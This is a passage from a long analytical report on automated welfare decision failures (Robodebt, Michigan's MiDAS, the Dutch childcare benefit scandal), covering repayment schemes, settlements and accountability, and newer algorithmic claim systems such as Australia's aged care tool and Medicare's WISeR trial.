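| Ombudsman | Agency files and legal advice | Power to make a binding ruling |
| State auditor | Records of the whole agency | Power to reverse individual decisions |
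| Court | Evidence and argument from both sides | Power to start a case, or keep one going without a dispute |
| Parliamentary inquiry | Testimony under oath | Speed |

Some of these gaps come from secrecy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended making the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. Doing this early could have helped in Australia, where anyone familiar with casual work might have spotted the problem with dividing a year's pay by 26. In Michigan, a lawyer with the logic tree could have seen within minutes that the answer "I needed the money" led to a finding of fraud.

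It would have done less for Dutch parents, because lawyers could already read the all-or-nothing rule in the Council of State's published rulings.

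## Stopping the systems and repaying people

When an agency accepts that a rule was unlawful, changing it protects only people whose cases come later. The agency must also stop collecting money under the old decisions, find everyone affected, reverse the decisions and pay refunds. Compensation for other losses usually comes last. In Australia, most refunds arrived about a year after the government stopped using income averaging, but some people will wait until at least mid-2028 for compensation.

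| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice ends | November 2019 | August 2015 | October 2019 |
| Refunds | Mostly late 2020 | US$20.8 million, announced August 2017 | Part of the compensation |
| First compensation | A$112 million, paid September 2022 | US$20 million, approved January 2024 | €30,000 per family, from 2021 |
| Further compensation | A$475 million, first payments expected from October 2026 | None | Claims for further loss, still under way in 2026 |

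### Collecting money after the decisions stop

Michigan's agency kept collecting on the old fraud findings until 2017, so a claimant could lose a tax refund because of a finding of a kind the agency no longer let its software make.

Australia collected about A$751 million under Robodebt, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), in which Justice Jonathan Beach approved the latest settlement. That is an average of about A$14.4 million a month over the scheme's 52 months. The department took money from people's later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

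The royal commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017, when its probable illegality was already apparent. At the average rate, a pause in collection from then on would have left recipients with about A$490 million that the state later had to give back:

34 months × A$14.4 million = about A$490 million

The true amount may be higher, because the scheme was still small in its first year. A pause would have cost the state much less, because people who really owed money could have paid after someone checked their debts. The state would have lost only the use of the money in the meantime.

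### Finding the people affected

Robodebt cases were not labelled in the tribunal's files, and the agency faced a similar problem on a larger scale when refunding people. It had to find out how it had calculated each of several hundred thousand debts. It could not tell this from the letters people had received, because the same program also produced debts based on payslips.

Services Australia's *Robodebt refunds* sets out who can get a refund. The agency must have used averaged tax data to raise the debt between 1 July 2015 and 19 November 2019, and the person must have repaid some of it. Debts based on payslips, bank statements or information from an employer are not refunded.

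For the first class action settlement, the agency had to sort the debts into categories again. Its *Implementation Plan for Settlement Distribution Scheme* (2021) included a check of a random sample, which was sensible because a debt in the wrong category would mean a wrong payment. Some people who had joined the class action learned only at this stage that they would receive nothing.

The 2026 settlement divides people more finely. Suppose the agency demanded A$4,000 from someone on the basis of averaging, collected A$1,000 and later recalculated the debt from payslips:

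| Recalculated debt | Fixed payment available in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A$600, less than the agency collected | A$1,750 without further proof |
| A$1,200, more than the agency collected | A$1,000 if the person shows that the false debt caused a loss |

The settlement excludes people whose debts were never based on averaging because they had answered the first letter with their own pay details. Beach thought this fair because the state had not raised an unlawful debt against them. Some of them objected, understandably, since they may have spent weeks looking for old payslips under the same threat as everyone else. But including them would have used money meant for people with unlawful debts to pay people whose debts were correct.

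Michigan had better records, at least by the time it settled. According to the State of Michigan, a mediator could see how many people the system had affected, how much the state had taken from them and how much it had already returned.

### Refunds and cancelled debts

The Australian government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion in Robodebts. Since it had collected about A$751 million, roughly A$1 billion of this consisted of demands that people had not yet paid. Cancelling those debts cost the state no cash and gave people nothing to spend, though it did free them from the debt. With the two class action settlements, the total comes to about A$2.4 billion:

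A$1,751 million + A$112 million + A$548.5 million = A$2,411.5 million

The last amount includes lawyers' fees and the cost of running the settlement, as well as the A$475 million for compensation.

Michigan refunded US$20.8 million after the agency's larger review, which covered 49,910 people. The refunds averaged about US$470 for each finding the agency reversed. Many of these people had presumably paid little or nothing by then, while others had lost thousands.

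The refunds covered penalties and interest that people had paid to the state. As Michigan Building Trades reported, Democrats in the state legislature complained that the refunds left out the costs that followed, such as late fees and court charges. They also said the agency had explained too little about how it calculated the total. Both complaints came from the governor's political opponents, but the first is hard to dispute, because a family that missed its rent when the state took its tax refund would get the tax refund back and still owe the late fee.

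A marketplace dispute rarely leads to further losses. eBay can hold the seller's money while the dispute is open and return $75 to the buyer within days. A benefit agency that takes thousands of dollars from someone with no savings and returns the money three years later also has to deal with the harm that person suffered in the meantime.

### Robodebt's two settlements

The first Robodebt settlement compensated people for the time they were without their money. Services Australia's *Explaining class action settlement payments* (2022) describes how the payments were calculated. The law firm Gordon Legal received A$10.3 million for its costs, which left A$101.7 million to share among the people in the class action. Each person's share depended on how much they had repaid and how long the agency had kept it.

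For example, someone who was without A$2,000 for three years would earn A$300 in simple interest at 5%. The agency calculated each person's interest at rates set by the court, then divided the remaining money in proportion to those amounts. About 394,000 people were eligible, and the average share was around A$260.

This formula used dates and amounts the agency already held, so nobody had to prove distress, and the agency could pay most people directly into their bank accounts. But two people who had each repaid A$2,000 for the same period received the same amount, even if one of them had become seriously ill from worry. A woman named Nicki, who had disputed a A$12,000 debt before giving in, told The New Daily (2020) that she was "devastated" that her pain was "only worth that much".

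The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled. Two members of the class applied in September 2024 to reopen the case, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. The government agreed to a new settlement a year later and did not ask for the first A$112 million back.

About 125,000 people registered for a share of the new A$475 million. The money does not all go to them:

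| Paid from the A$475 million | Amount |
|---|---|
| Omni Bridgeway, which financed the new case | A$35 million |
| Eight people who led the two cases | A$170,000 |
| Barristers who tested the settlement for the court | Up to A$130,000 |
| Left for the people affected | About A$439.7 million |

The remainder averages about A$3,500 per registered person. Omni Bridgeway had asked for A$71.25 million. Beach accepted that probably nobody else would have financed the case, but thought the amount too high for the risk the company had taken. The company has since appealed, as Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*. If it won the full amount, the average would fall by about A$290.

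In September 2026, AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that people would receive the money before the end of the year. In the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, however, ministers said only that Gordon Legal was expected to start paying by then.

The schedule has slipped further since the judgment. In June, Beach expected the fixed payments to be finished by February 2027 and the individually assessed payments by the end of July 2028. By 21 October, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* scheduled the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the *start* of the individually assessed payments for mid-2028. Someone who received a false debt in 2016 and chose individual assessment would therefore wait about 12 years for full compensation.

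The government also had to prevent the payments from reducing people's benefits. Under the simplified income test used earlier, a payment of A$1,750 counted as one fortnight's income would reduce that fortnight's benefit by up to A$825. Parliament passed a law in September 2026 to prevent such reductions, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Recipients must still report any increase in their bank balance, which can affect benefits that depend on savings.

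### Michigan's cut-off date

Michigan's settlement paid far more per person than the Australian ones but reached far fewer people. The case had taken nearly nine years, and about 3,200 people shared the US$20 million, an average of US$6,250 before legal fees. Their lawyer, Michael Pitt, told Bridge Michigan that everyone would recover more than they had lost, and that people who had suffered a traumatic event because of the accusation would get much more.

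Many of the roughly 40,000 people wrongly accused had never had money taken, so they would not have qualified for repayment in any case. Others were excluded because the Michigan Supreme Court in 2019 limited the class to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, six months before the lawsuit began.

A claimant who first lost wages on 10 March could share in the settlement, but one who first lost them on 8 March could not, even if the state kept taking money from both for another year. People excluded this way could still get a refund through the agency's own review.

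Short deadlines for suing a state let officials investigate while memories are fresh and help governments plan their budgets. Neither reason is strong here, because the evidence was in the agency's own database and the agency was still defending the system in 2015. The deadline kept the earliest victims from suing, though they had the least chance of knowing that thousands of others had received the same accusation.

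### Flat payments and individual assessment

In December 2020 the Dutch government tried to pay victims quickly by promising €30,000 to each family that had suffered from the childcare benefit controls, even if the tax authority had reclaimed much less. Officials first briefly checked whether the family qualified. They then made a fuller assessment, after which parents who had lost more than €30,000 could claim more.

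The €30,000 payment covered the full amount for a family that had wrongly been made to repay €10,000, as in the earlier example, and left €20,000 for other harm. It was only an advance for a family that had repaid €80,000 over several years and lost its home.

The offer also increased the number of applications. Early estimates put the number of affected families at about 26,000, but almost 70,000 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023. Officials accepted more than 40,000 of them. Every application needed at least a brief check, which took staff away from the full assessments. Families with the largest losses therefore tended to wait longest for a final answer.

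Flat payments to 40,000 families come to €1.2 billion. By 2022 the government expected the whole operation to cost more than €5 billion, and later estimates were higher. Much of the difference went on further losses, family debts, support for children and administration. In 2025 the government was aiming to finish the remaining claims by the end of 2027, seven years after it announced a quick solution.

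Australia has used smaller flat payments, with different rules about what else a person can claim:

| Scheme | Flat payment | Individual assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefit | €30,000 per family | In addition to the flat payment |
| Robodebt, 2026 settlement | A$1,750 or A$1,000 per person | Instead of the flat payment |
| Income apportionment | Up to A$600 per debt | None, and accepting ends any compensation claim |

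The Robodebt arrangement should reduce the backlog, because people who take the A$1,750 payment cannot also ask for an assessment. People who choose an assessment instead can claim up to A$20,000 for distress and similar harm, up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness, and further sums for financial loss. They need evidence and must wait at least a year longer.

Assessing a small claim costs a lot relative to the amount claimed. Gordon Legal estimated that running the scheme would cost A$56.9 million, or about A$455 for each registered person. That average covers both fixed payments and full assessments, and a full assessment must cost much more to carry out than a fixed payment. Spending A$1,000 to find out whether someone should get A$1,750 or A$1,500 would make little sense, but the same work is easy to justify for a claim of A$50,000.

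The scheme for income apportionment, the other unlawful way of dividing pay between fortnights, is simpler still. According to Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*, it covers debts for periods as far back as 2003, and people have until 29 January 2027 to apply. The payment depends only on the size of the debt:

| Total debt | Payment |
|---|---|
| Less than A$200 | The full amount |
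| A$200–1,999 | A$200 |
| A$2,000–4,999 | A$400 |
| A$5,000 or more | A$600 |

An official can work out the payment in seconds, but the amounts are rough. A person with a debt of A$1,999 gets A$200, while a person with a debt of A$2,000 gets A$400. A person with a A$20,000 debt gets 3% of it, whether apportionment made the debt A$50 or A$5,000 too high. Someone whose debt was A$5,000 too high would do better to ask for a review of it before accepting the payment, because anyone who accepts gives up the right to seek further compensation for that debt.

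### Making people apply

Both Australian schemes require people to come forward, which makes them cheaper but leaves many people out. Only about 34% of those in the Robodebt class action registered for the 2026 settlement. The others will receive nothing from it, even if Robodebt harmed them.

Beach thought many people in the class probably "struggle to deal with any kind of bureaucracy or officialdom", so he did not read the low figure as a sign of dissatisfaction. He allowed late registrations until 15 May 2026 and readmitted more than 500 people who had earlier left the class action. But he kept the requirement to register, which Justice Murphy had viewed differently in 2021.

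Fraudsters made registration harder by sending fake messages about the settlement. In *Don't fall for fake robodebt messages* (2025), Services Australia warned people to check that any message about the settlement was genuine, and said that its own messages would never contain a link. This was good advice, but it left people who had received false debts from the government to judge whether a government offer of money was real.

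The agency could probably have paid many people without an application, since it had already sent them refunds and the first settlement. The obstacle was that the pool held only about A$440 million. Giving a fixed payment to all 381,000 people who had repaid money would have cost between A$381 million and A$667 million, depending on their categories. The fixed payments are as large as they are partly because most people did not register.

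In August 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that the agencies behind the Targeted Compliance Framework have a plan for measuring the scale of any error and correcting it promptly, with options for "large-scale remediation (not only case-by-case)". An agency with such a plan would know before a failure how to find the affected records and which payments it could make automatically.

In October 2026 the government invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation for unlawfully suspended payments, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). It evidently knew whom to invite, so where its records also show how long each suspension lasted, it could pay a basic amount without an application and let people claim for any larger loss. This would be as fast as the Dutch flat payment, but the sum would be small enough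 not to attract tens of thousands of weak claims.

### Harm that repayment cannot undo

Some losses grow while people wait for repayment. The legislators who criticised the refunds said Michigan families had lost homes or gone bankrupt after false fraud findings. A later payment can help with a deposit on another home, but it does not restore the old one or erase years of bad credit.

Mental harm is harder to measure and prove. One objector to the 2026 Robodebt settlement pointed out that people in severe hardship often could not afford medical help, so they have no records of their illness. Beach expected Gordon Legal to take a sensible approach to missing documents. These people can also receive the fixed payment without medical evidence, although it may be far less than their illness would justify.

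The 2026 settlement is the first to include bereaved relatives. Beach wrote that many deaths connected to a Robodebt had been documented. Someone close to a person who died can claim if the debt materially contributed to the death, even if it was not the only cause, and the claimant developed a recognised psychiatric illness as a result. These claims always need individual assessment, so relatives must give evidence about the death and their own health, and they may wait until 2028 or later for an answer.

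Two mothers whose sons had died spoke at the approval hearing. Beach praised their courage and said no amount of money could make up for the suffering the scheme had caused.

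## Who was held responsible

Taxpayers paid for the refunds and compensation, and few of the people who designed, approved or defended the systems faced a personal penalty. Dutch ministers resigned, though most stayed in office until a new government took over. Australian inquiries examined individual ministers and officials for more than three years. In Michigan, claimants sued officials, the state and the companies that supplied the software.

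### Robodebt's ministers

The royal commission criticised four ministers. In the sealed chapter of its report, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission quotes, it found that Scott Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" in 2015. He had not asked why the need for new legislation, stated in his February brief, was missing from the final proposal.

The Goulburn Post reported that Christian Porter, the next social services minister, should at least have told his department to show him any legal advice it had. Stuart Robert had defended the debts with statistics that he "knew could not be right", according to a passage Bill Shorten read out at a press conference (Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). The fourth minister, Alan Tudge, denied the finding that he had abused his power by using recipients' information in the media.

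The public service's code of conduct does not cover ministers. Morrison was the only minister among the six people whom the royal commission referred to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission cleared him of corrupt conduct and rejected the view that he should have realised the proposal was misleading. The proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio in that budget, and ministers relied on department heads to confirm that officials had dealt with any legal problems.

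The inquiries disagreed about what Morrison would have learned by asking. The royal commission thought Serena Wilson, a senior official in his department, would have told him that the other department had apparently dropped income averaging. That might have led him to ask how the scheme could still save so much money without averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought he would have been told that his officials now understood the plan better and considered it lawful. That would have given him little reason to object.

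AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair* reported that Morrison welcomed the result and said the departments' advice had been wrong. If ministers can rely on such advice, accountability depends on whether officials answer for giving it.

### Robodebt's officials

In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of federal officials, announced that 12 people had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. It named only the two former department heads. The corruption findings came 18 months later.

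| Official | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Kathryn Campbell, former head of the Department of Human Services | 12 breaches of the code | No sanction possible |
| Renée Leon, her successor | 13 breaches of the code | No sanction possible |
| Ten unnamed current and former employees | 72 breaches of the code | Reprimands, fines or demotions recommended for the four still employed, one of whom retired first |
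| Mark Withnell, former manager at the Department of Human Services | Serious corrupt conduct in 2015 | No referral to prosecutors |
| Serena Wilson, former deputy head of the Department of Social Services | Serious corrupt conduct in 2017 | No referral to prosecutors |

The number of breaches is a poor guide to who did more harm. Investigators upheld six allegations against Campbell, each involving breaches of two parts of the code, and four against Leon, some involving breaches of as many as four parts. Two of the allegations against Leon concerned misleading the Ombudsman, and another concerned delays in telling her minister about the Solicitor-General's advice and in ending averaging. One against Campbell was that she resumed averaging in August 2017, when she knew or should have known that the debts might be inaccurate.

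Parliament had to amend the law in August 2024 to make clear that the commissioner could investigate former department heads. Even then, the only consequence was that they had to disclose the findings, if asked, when seeking public service work in the next five years.

Some of the royal commission's most serious findings against Campbell remain in dispute. The commission found that she was knowingly involved in misleading the cabinet committee, and that she had stopped work on legal advice so that the Ombudsman would not learn the scheme was unlawful. It also found that she had told the consulting firm PwC not to deliver a nearly finished report, for which her department then paid in full. The public service inquiry re-examined the evidence and did not uphold allegations on any of these three subjects. The National Anti-Corruption Commission also cleared her of corrupt conduct. It asked PwC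 for records of an instruction to leave the report unfinished, and the firm produced eight documents, none of which contained such an instruction.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided in April 2024 to take no action on the six referrals. The inspector who oversees the commission then found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A former High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the referrals, and an investigation began in April 2025.

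That investigation found that Withnell told two officials at the Department of Social Services that the revised plan would not involve averaging, although he knew it would. He also deleted the reference to averaging from the proposal. But by the time the cabinet committee met, the two officials knew that averaging was still part of the plan and had come to accept that it was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission was not satisfied that Withnell had meant to mislead the committee itself. Wilson's misconduct was to mislead the Ombudsman in 2017.

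Dishonestly influencing a public official carried up to five years in prison. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because the strongest evidence against them came from their own answers in its investigation. The law lets the Commission compel people to answer but does not let prosecutors use those answers against them in a criminal trial. The Commission concluded that the remaining evidence could not prove the offences beyond reasonable doubt.

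This rule makes it easier to find out what happened but harder to punish anyone for it. The public learned that Withnell had known about the averaging all along, which he might never have admitted if what he said could have been used to send him to prison. Other sanctions were no longer available either, because he and Wilson had retired.

According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, told parliament the day after the findings that all investigations arising from the royal commission had finished. The agency had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning in 2017. She called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

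### The Dutch cabinet, fines and prosecutors

The Dutch cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, a month after the parliamentary committee's report. Menno Snel, the junior minister responsible for the benefit, had already resigned in December 2019. Eric Wiebes, who had held that post earlier, left the cabinet immediately in January 2021.

The other ministers stayed on as caretakers. The resignation was a public acceptance of responsibility, but it shortened Prime Minister Mark Rutte's term by only about two months, because an election was already due in March. His party won the most seats, and he led the next government as well.

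The finance ministry reported its own tax authority to prosecutors in May 2020 for possible extortion and discrimination by officials. Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to bring charges, because the tax authority was part of the state and therefore immune from prosecution, and because they found no evidence that individual officials had committed those crimes. An official who applied the all-or-nothing rule was following an interpretation that the Council of State had approved for years, so criminal intent would have been hard to prove.

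The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for unlawfully using nationality in its childcare benefit checks. In April 2022 it added €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of more than 270,000 suspected fraudsters. Together the fines came to about 0.5% of the €1.2 billion that the state spent on flat payments to families. One part of the state paid the fines to another, so they were a formal finding of fault and no official lost money.

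### Michigan: suing the state and its suppliers

American law made it hard for claimants to get damages from anyone. The federal civil rights law they used allows damages against individual officials but not against a state itself, and the Sixth Circuit found that the last two officials in the MiDAS case were immune.

Grant Bauserman and other claimants took a different route and sued the agency in state court for violating Michigan's constitution. The agency argued that they could not claim damages for that. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that they could. It recognised two exceptions:

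- Michigan's constitution has given another branch of government the job of enforcing the right in question.
- Another branch has already provided an adequate remedy.

The second exception would matter if, for example, the legislature created a scheme to fully compensate people for false fraud findings. The agency's refunds covered only the money it had taken, so they could not replace a claim over a lost home or ruined credit. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan*, a guide by a group that campaigns for the right to sue governments, notes that the court also ruled out governmental immunity as a defence.

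In *Bauserman*, the court allowed the claimants to seek damages for what they alleged, but did not decide that the notices or fraud findings had been unconstitutional. The state settled before a trial. Under the ruling, claimants could hold the agency responsible for its own policy even if no official had controlled every step. This suits automated decisions, where one person may write the rule, another may approve the letter and a third may decide how to send it.

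Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reported that about 40,000 workers could sue. But the court's earlier ruling on deadlines meant far fewer could join this case.

The software suppliers paid US$180,000 to settle with four claimants, an average of US$45,000 each before legal fees. This was more per person than the state later paid, but the settlement covered no one else. A private company is liable under the federal civil rights law only if a court treats its conduct as the state's own. This is easier to argue if the company helped shape the decisions than if it only sold a database. CSG, one of the firms on the project, had urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud. The settlement did not resolve how far a supplier is responsible for a rule that its client asked it to build.

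If an agency chooses a faulty rule and the supplier programs it correctly, the agency deserves most of the blame. The supplier's share grows if it proposed the rule, knew the results were wrong or kept the agency from checking them. A contract can settle some of this in advance by stating who checks that the rule complies with the law and who must stop the system if it doesn't.

### Was automation or culture to blame?

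The royal commission wrote that "removing the human element" was "a key factor in the harm", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Paul Henman, a researcher at the University of Queensland, argues that Robodebt was a failure of institutional culture, not technology.

Anton van den Hengel, an AI researcher, takes a similar view. In an email quoted in the University of Adelaide's *A failure of artificial intelligence* (2021), he wrote of the technology, "The problem is that it was asked to do something daft," and added that it had done what it was asked "very effectively". He is right about averaging, which the software carried out exactly as the planners intended, but his assessment is too generous given the online system's programming faults.

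Staff had used averaging as a last resort for decades without a comparable scandal, which supports the royal commission's findings. The ANU Policy Brief *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt* makes the same point about the agency's data-matching, which staff had always overseen until the agency automated every step from the calculation to the debt notice.

Other evidence fits Henman's argument better, because adding staff does not correct a rule that the staff have to follow. Averaging remained common after Tudge restored a manual step in 2017, and Dutch officials decided every case themselves.

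The department's culture also helps explain why warnings had so little effect. The public service inquiry found that Campbell had created and allowed a culture that kept the department from properly considering problems with the scheme. That culture included aggressive and abusive behaviour by one of her deputies. The National Anti-Corruption Commission blamed Withnell's conduct partly on unrealistic deadlines, pressure from a superior, and his colleagues' "profound ignorance" of social security law. A department more open to bad news might have acted on the lawyers' doubts in 2014 or Colleen Taylor's complaints in 2016.

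But a bad culture alone could not have affected hundreds of thousands of people so quickly. At the 2014 rate of about 30,000 reviews a year, staff would have needed almost 29 years to work through the 866,857 matches in the plan. Even if they had used income averaging in every review, journalists and tribunals would have had years to notice before most people received a debt. Van den Hengel accepts part of this in *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures* (Bushell-Embling, 2023), saying that automation "magnifies" the effect of human decisions.

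Officials' decisions therefore explain why the rule was unlawful and why it survived so many warnings, while automation explains how it reached so many people so quickly. Henman's view goes too far if it means the same department could have done similar harm by hand. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the royal commission also criticised the suppression of concerns, so the commission's view does not rule out a cultural cause.

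A third view, put forward in Whiteford's *Debt by design* (2021), is that the scheme was "intentional, and not the result of mistakes in design or implementation". Later evidence partly supports this, because the planners intended to average the pay of people who did not respond. It gives less support to the idea that they all meant to break the law, since the National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that two of the main planners, Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, honestly believed the scheme needed no new legislation.

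### Who gained from wrong decisions

The brief that Morrison signed in February 2015 linked the 866,857 reviews to savings of about A$1 billion, or roughly A$1,150 per review. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that only averaging by default could produce savings that large, and that the finance department must have understood this.

Once a government has counted such savings in its budget, a minister who stops the programme has to find the money elsewhere. The estimate also includes false debts alongside genuine ones until somebody challenges them. The royal commission therefore recommended that agencies give the finance department the assumptions and data behind such savings, so that it could test them. A small trial using payslips would have shown how much of the A$1 billion people actually owed.

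The Dutch authorities expected their extra fraud controls to recover enough money to cover their cost, which gave staff a reason to prefer full repayment to a proportionate amount. Michigan had a more direct incentive to find fraud, because a fraud finding brought a large penalty into a state fund and an innocent overpayment did not.

These incentives discouraged people from looking closely at a result that seemed profitable, but they do not prove that anyone knowingly invented debts. Australia's Robodebt scheme looked profitable but brought the government no financial gain and significant costs, according to the University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes*.

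People on benefits also can't switch to another agency if theirs treats them badly, and the agency may even spend less if some give up. eBay usually gains little from deciding a $75 dispute for the wrong side, and it loses fees if buyers leave. It therefore has a reason to keep the process tolerable, but a weaker reason to get each decision right, since the buyers who lost in Rule's study kept buying.

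In principle, voters and public auditors give benefit claimants some of the protection that shoppers get from competition. Australian voters were slow to provide it. They re-elected the government in May 2019, while Robodebt was still running, and the royal commission began only after a different party won power in 2022. Most voters never received a false debt, and many approve of strict checks on claimants.

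Public inquiries and auditors did more, because they could demand records from the agencies. No public auditor routinely checks eBay's closed cases, so outsiders know much less about its errors than about Robodebt's, even though eBay has decided far more disputes.

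## AI systems that now decide claims, and the rules they face

In November 2025, a little over two years after the royal commission reported on Robodebt, Australia began using software to make the final decision on how much home care the government funds for an older person. Two months later, the United States began a trial in which private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain procedures. An American insurer is defending a lawsuit over a prediction tool, and an arbitration body offers decisions drafted by AI.

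| System | What the software does | Who can change the result | How an error could come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Assessment Tool, Australian health department | Sets the funding level and priority for home care | Staff can correct the answers entered, but not the result | Reviews and complaints |
| WISeR, US Medicare | Helps contractors decide whether to approve a procedure | A clinician, who must review every denial | Appeals and checks by Medicare |
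| nH Predict, UnitedHealth | Predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital | Company staff, though claimants say they rarely depart from the prediction | Appeals and a lawsuit |
| AI arbitrator, American Arbitration Association | Drafts decisions in construction disputes | A human arbitrator, who signs the decision | Objections from the parties |

### Australia's aged care tool

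An assessor visits or phones an older person and records details such as how well they move around, remember things and manage daily tasks. A tool then scores the answers and uses rules to place the person in one of eight funding classes, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority for care.

The aged care minister, Sam Rae, insists that the assessment algorithm is not AI, according to AAP's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm*. He seems to be right, since the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* also describes a "rules-based algorithm". However, Robodebt also used fixed rules.

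Early guidance from the department promised assessors an override, but the government decided to remove it in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to Senate inquiry evidence reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reports that some assessors have since resigned because they did not want to approve results they considered harmful. It also reports that a 91-year-old Melbourne man died during a ten-month wait for care, though it is unclear from this account whether earlier care would have prolonged his life.

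The tool also repeatedly underrated the urgency of motor neurone disease, which can disable a person within months. In June 2026 the government created a separate priority route for people with the disease. An assessor with the power to override the tool could have moved the first such patient up the queue on the day of the visit.

In roughly seven months, people asked for 989 reviews of the tool's decisions, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system, according to Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. That is about ten times the earlier monthly rate, though publicity may have encouraged some of the requests. The department had finished 606 of them by early June:

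| Outcome | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Outcome not given | 65 |

Of the 606 decisions, reviewers are known to have upheld or changed 224. They changed 59% of those 224, or 22% of all 606, but neither percentage is the tool's error rate.

These reviewers presumably changed results mainly by correcting answers that assessors had entered. That helps someone whose assessor entered a wrong answer, but not someone whose answers are right and whose score is still too low, because the same answers will produce the same score. Critics say that even a tribunal can only order another assessment by the software. If so, an aged care claimant is in a weaker position than a Robodebt recipient, whose debt the tribunal could set aside.

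In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had also failed to follow two of the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations. One was to explain automated decisions in plain language, publish the rules behind them and give people a way to seek review. The other was to have a body audit such decisions.

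The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct, so the error rate is still unknown. The department pointed to 22,000 trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. The Ombudsman replied that both involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. They could show that the questions make sense, but they are weaker evidence that the final scoring rules put people in the right class.

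Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that the tool combines 11 separate tests, each with its own errors. If each test were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people:

0.95¹¹ = about 57%

This does not mean that 43% of people get the wrong funding. Many errors would be too small to move someone into another class, and some would cancel out. The department could find out how many matter by having experienced clinicians assess a random sample of people without seeing the tool's result.

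On 6 October the department published information about how the tool classifies people. The Ombudsman was not yet sure that outside experts could use this information to reproduce a result. If so, they could work out how the tool treats a particular illness without waiting for a patient to complain.

The Ombudsman recommended a law letting officials replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department noted the recommendation but preferred a narrower route for complex cases. It argues that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out more fairly. This is a serious objection to an unrestricted override, since an assessor who often changed results out of sympathy could push other assessors' clients further down the queue.

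Requiring written reasons and comparing assessors' decisions would limit that risk. The department could also use overrides to find where its rules fail. If assessors kept raising the priority of people with one disease, the department could correct the rule for all of them. It could collect much of this information even now by asking assessors to record when they disagree.

A review process for exceptional circumstances is due to begin in January 2027, and an independent review should report in the first half of the year. But in its interim report, a Senate committee called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors can override the tool, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). A bill by the opposition senator Anne Ruston would also let people assessed since 1 November 2025 ask for a new assessment if they believe the tool got theirs wrong.

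### Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval

Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. Since January 2026, patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have needed approval for certain procedures, including some steroid injections and back operations. The requirement is part of a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Six contractors review the requests, using AI to assess whether the treatment is clinically appropriate and fits Medicare's coverage rules (Yaver, 2026, *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden*).

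A clinician must review every denial. This puts the human check where a mistake would harm the patient most, but a clinician with a long queue may approve the software's denials without much thought.

The contractors' pay is a more obvious weakness. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that they earn a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim, but lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. If patients appealed as rarely and won as often as they do in Medicare Advantage, contractors would lose their payment in only about 9% of denials, so they would usually earn as much from a wrong denial as from a correct one.

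The first published results, from a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA*, cover how much care people received. The study compared the six states with others over the first six months. Steroid injections into the spine fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%, with no significant change in services outside the trial. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, notes that the data were not restricted to Medicare patients, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

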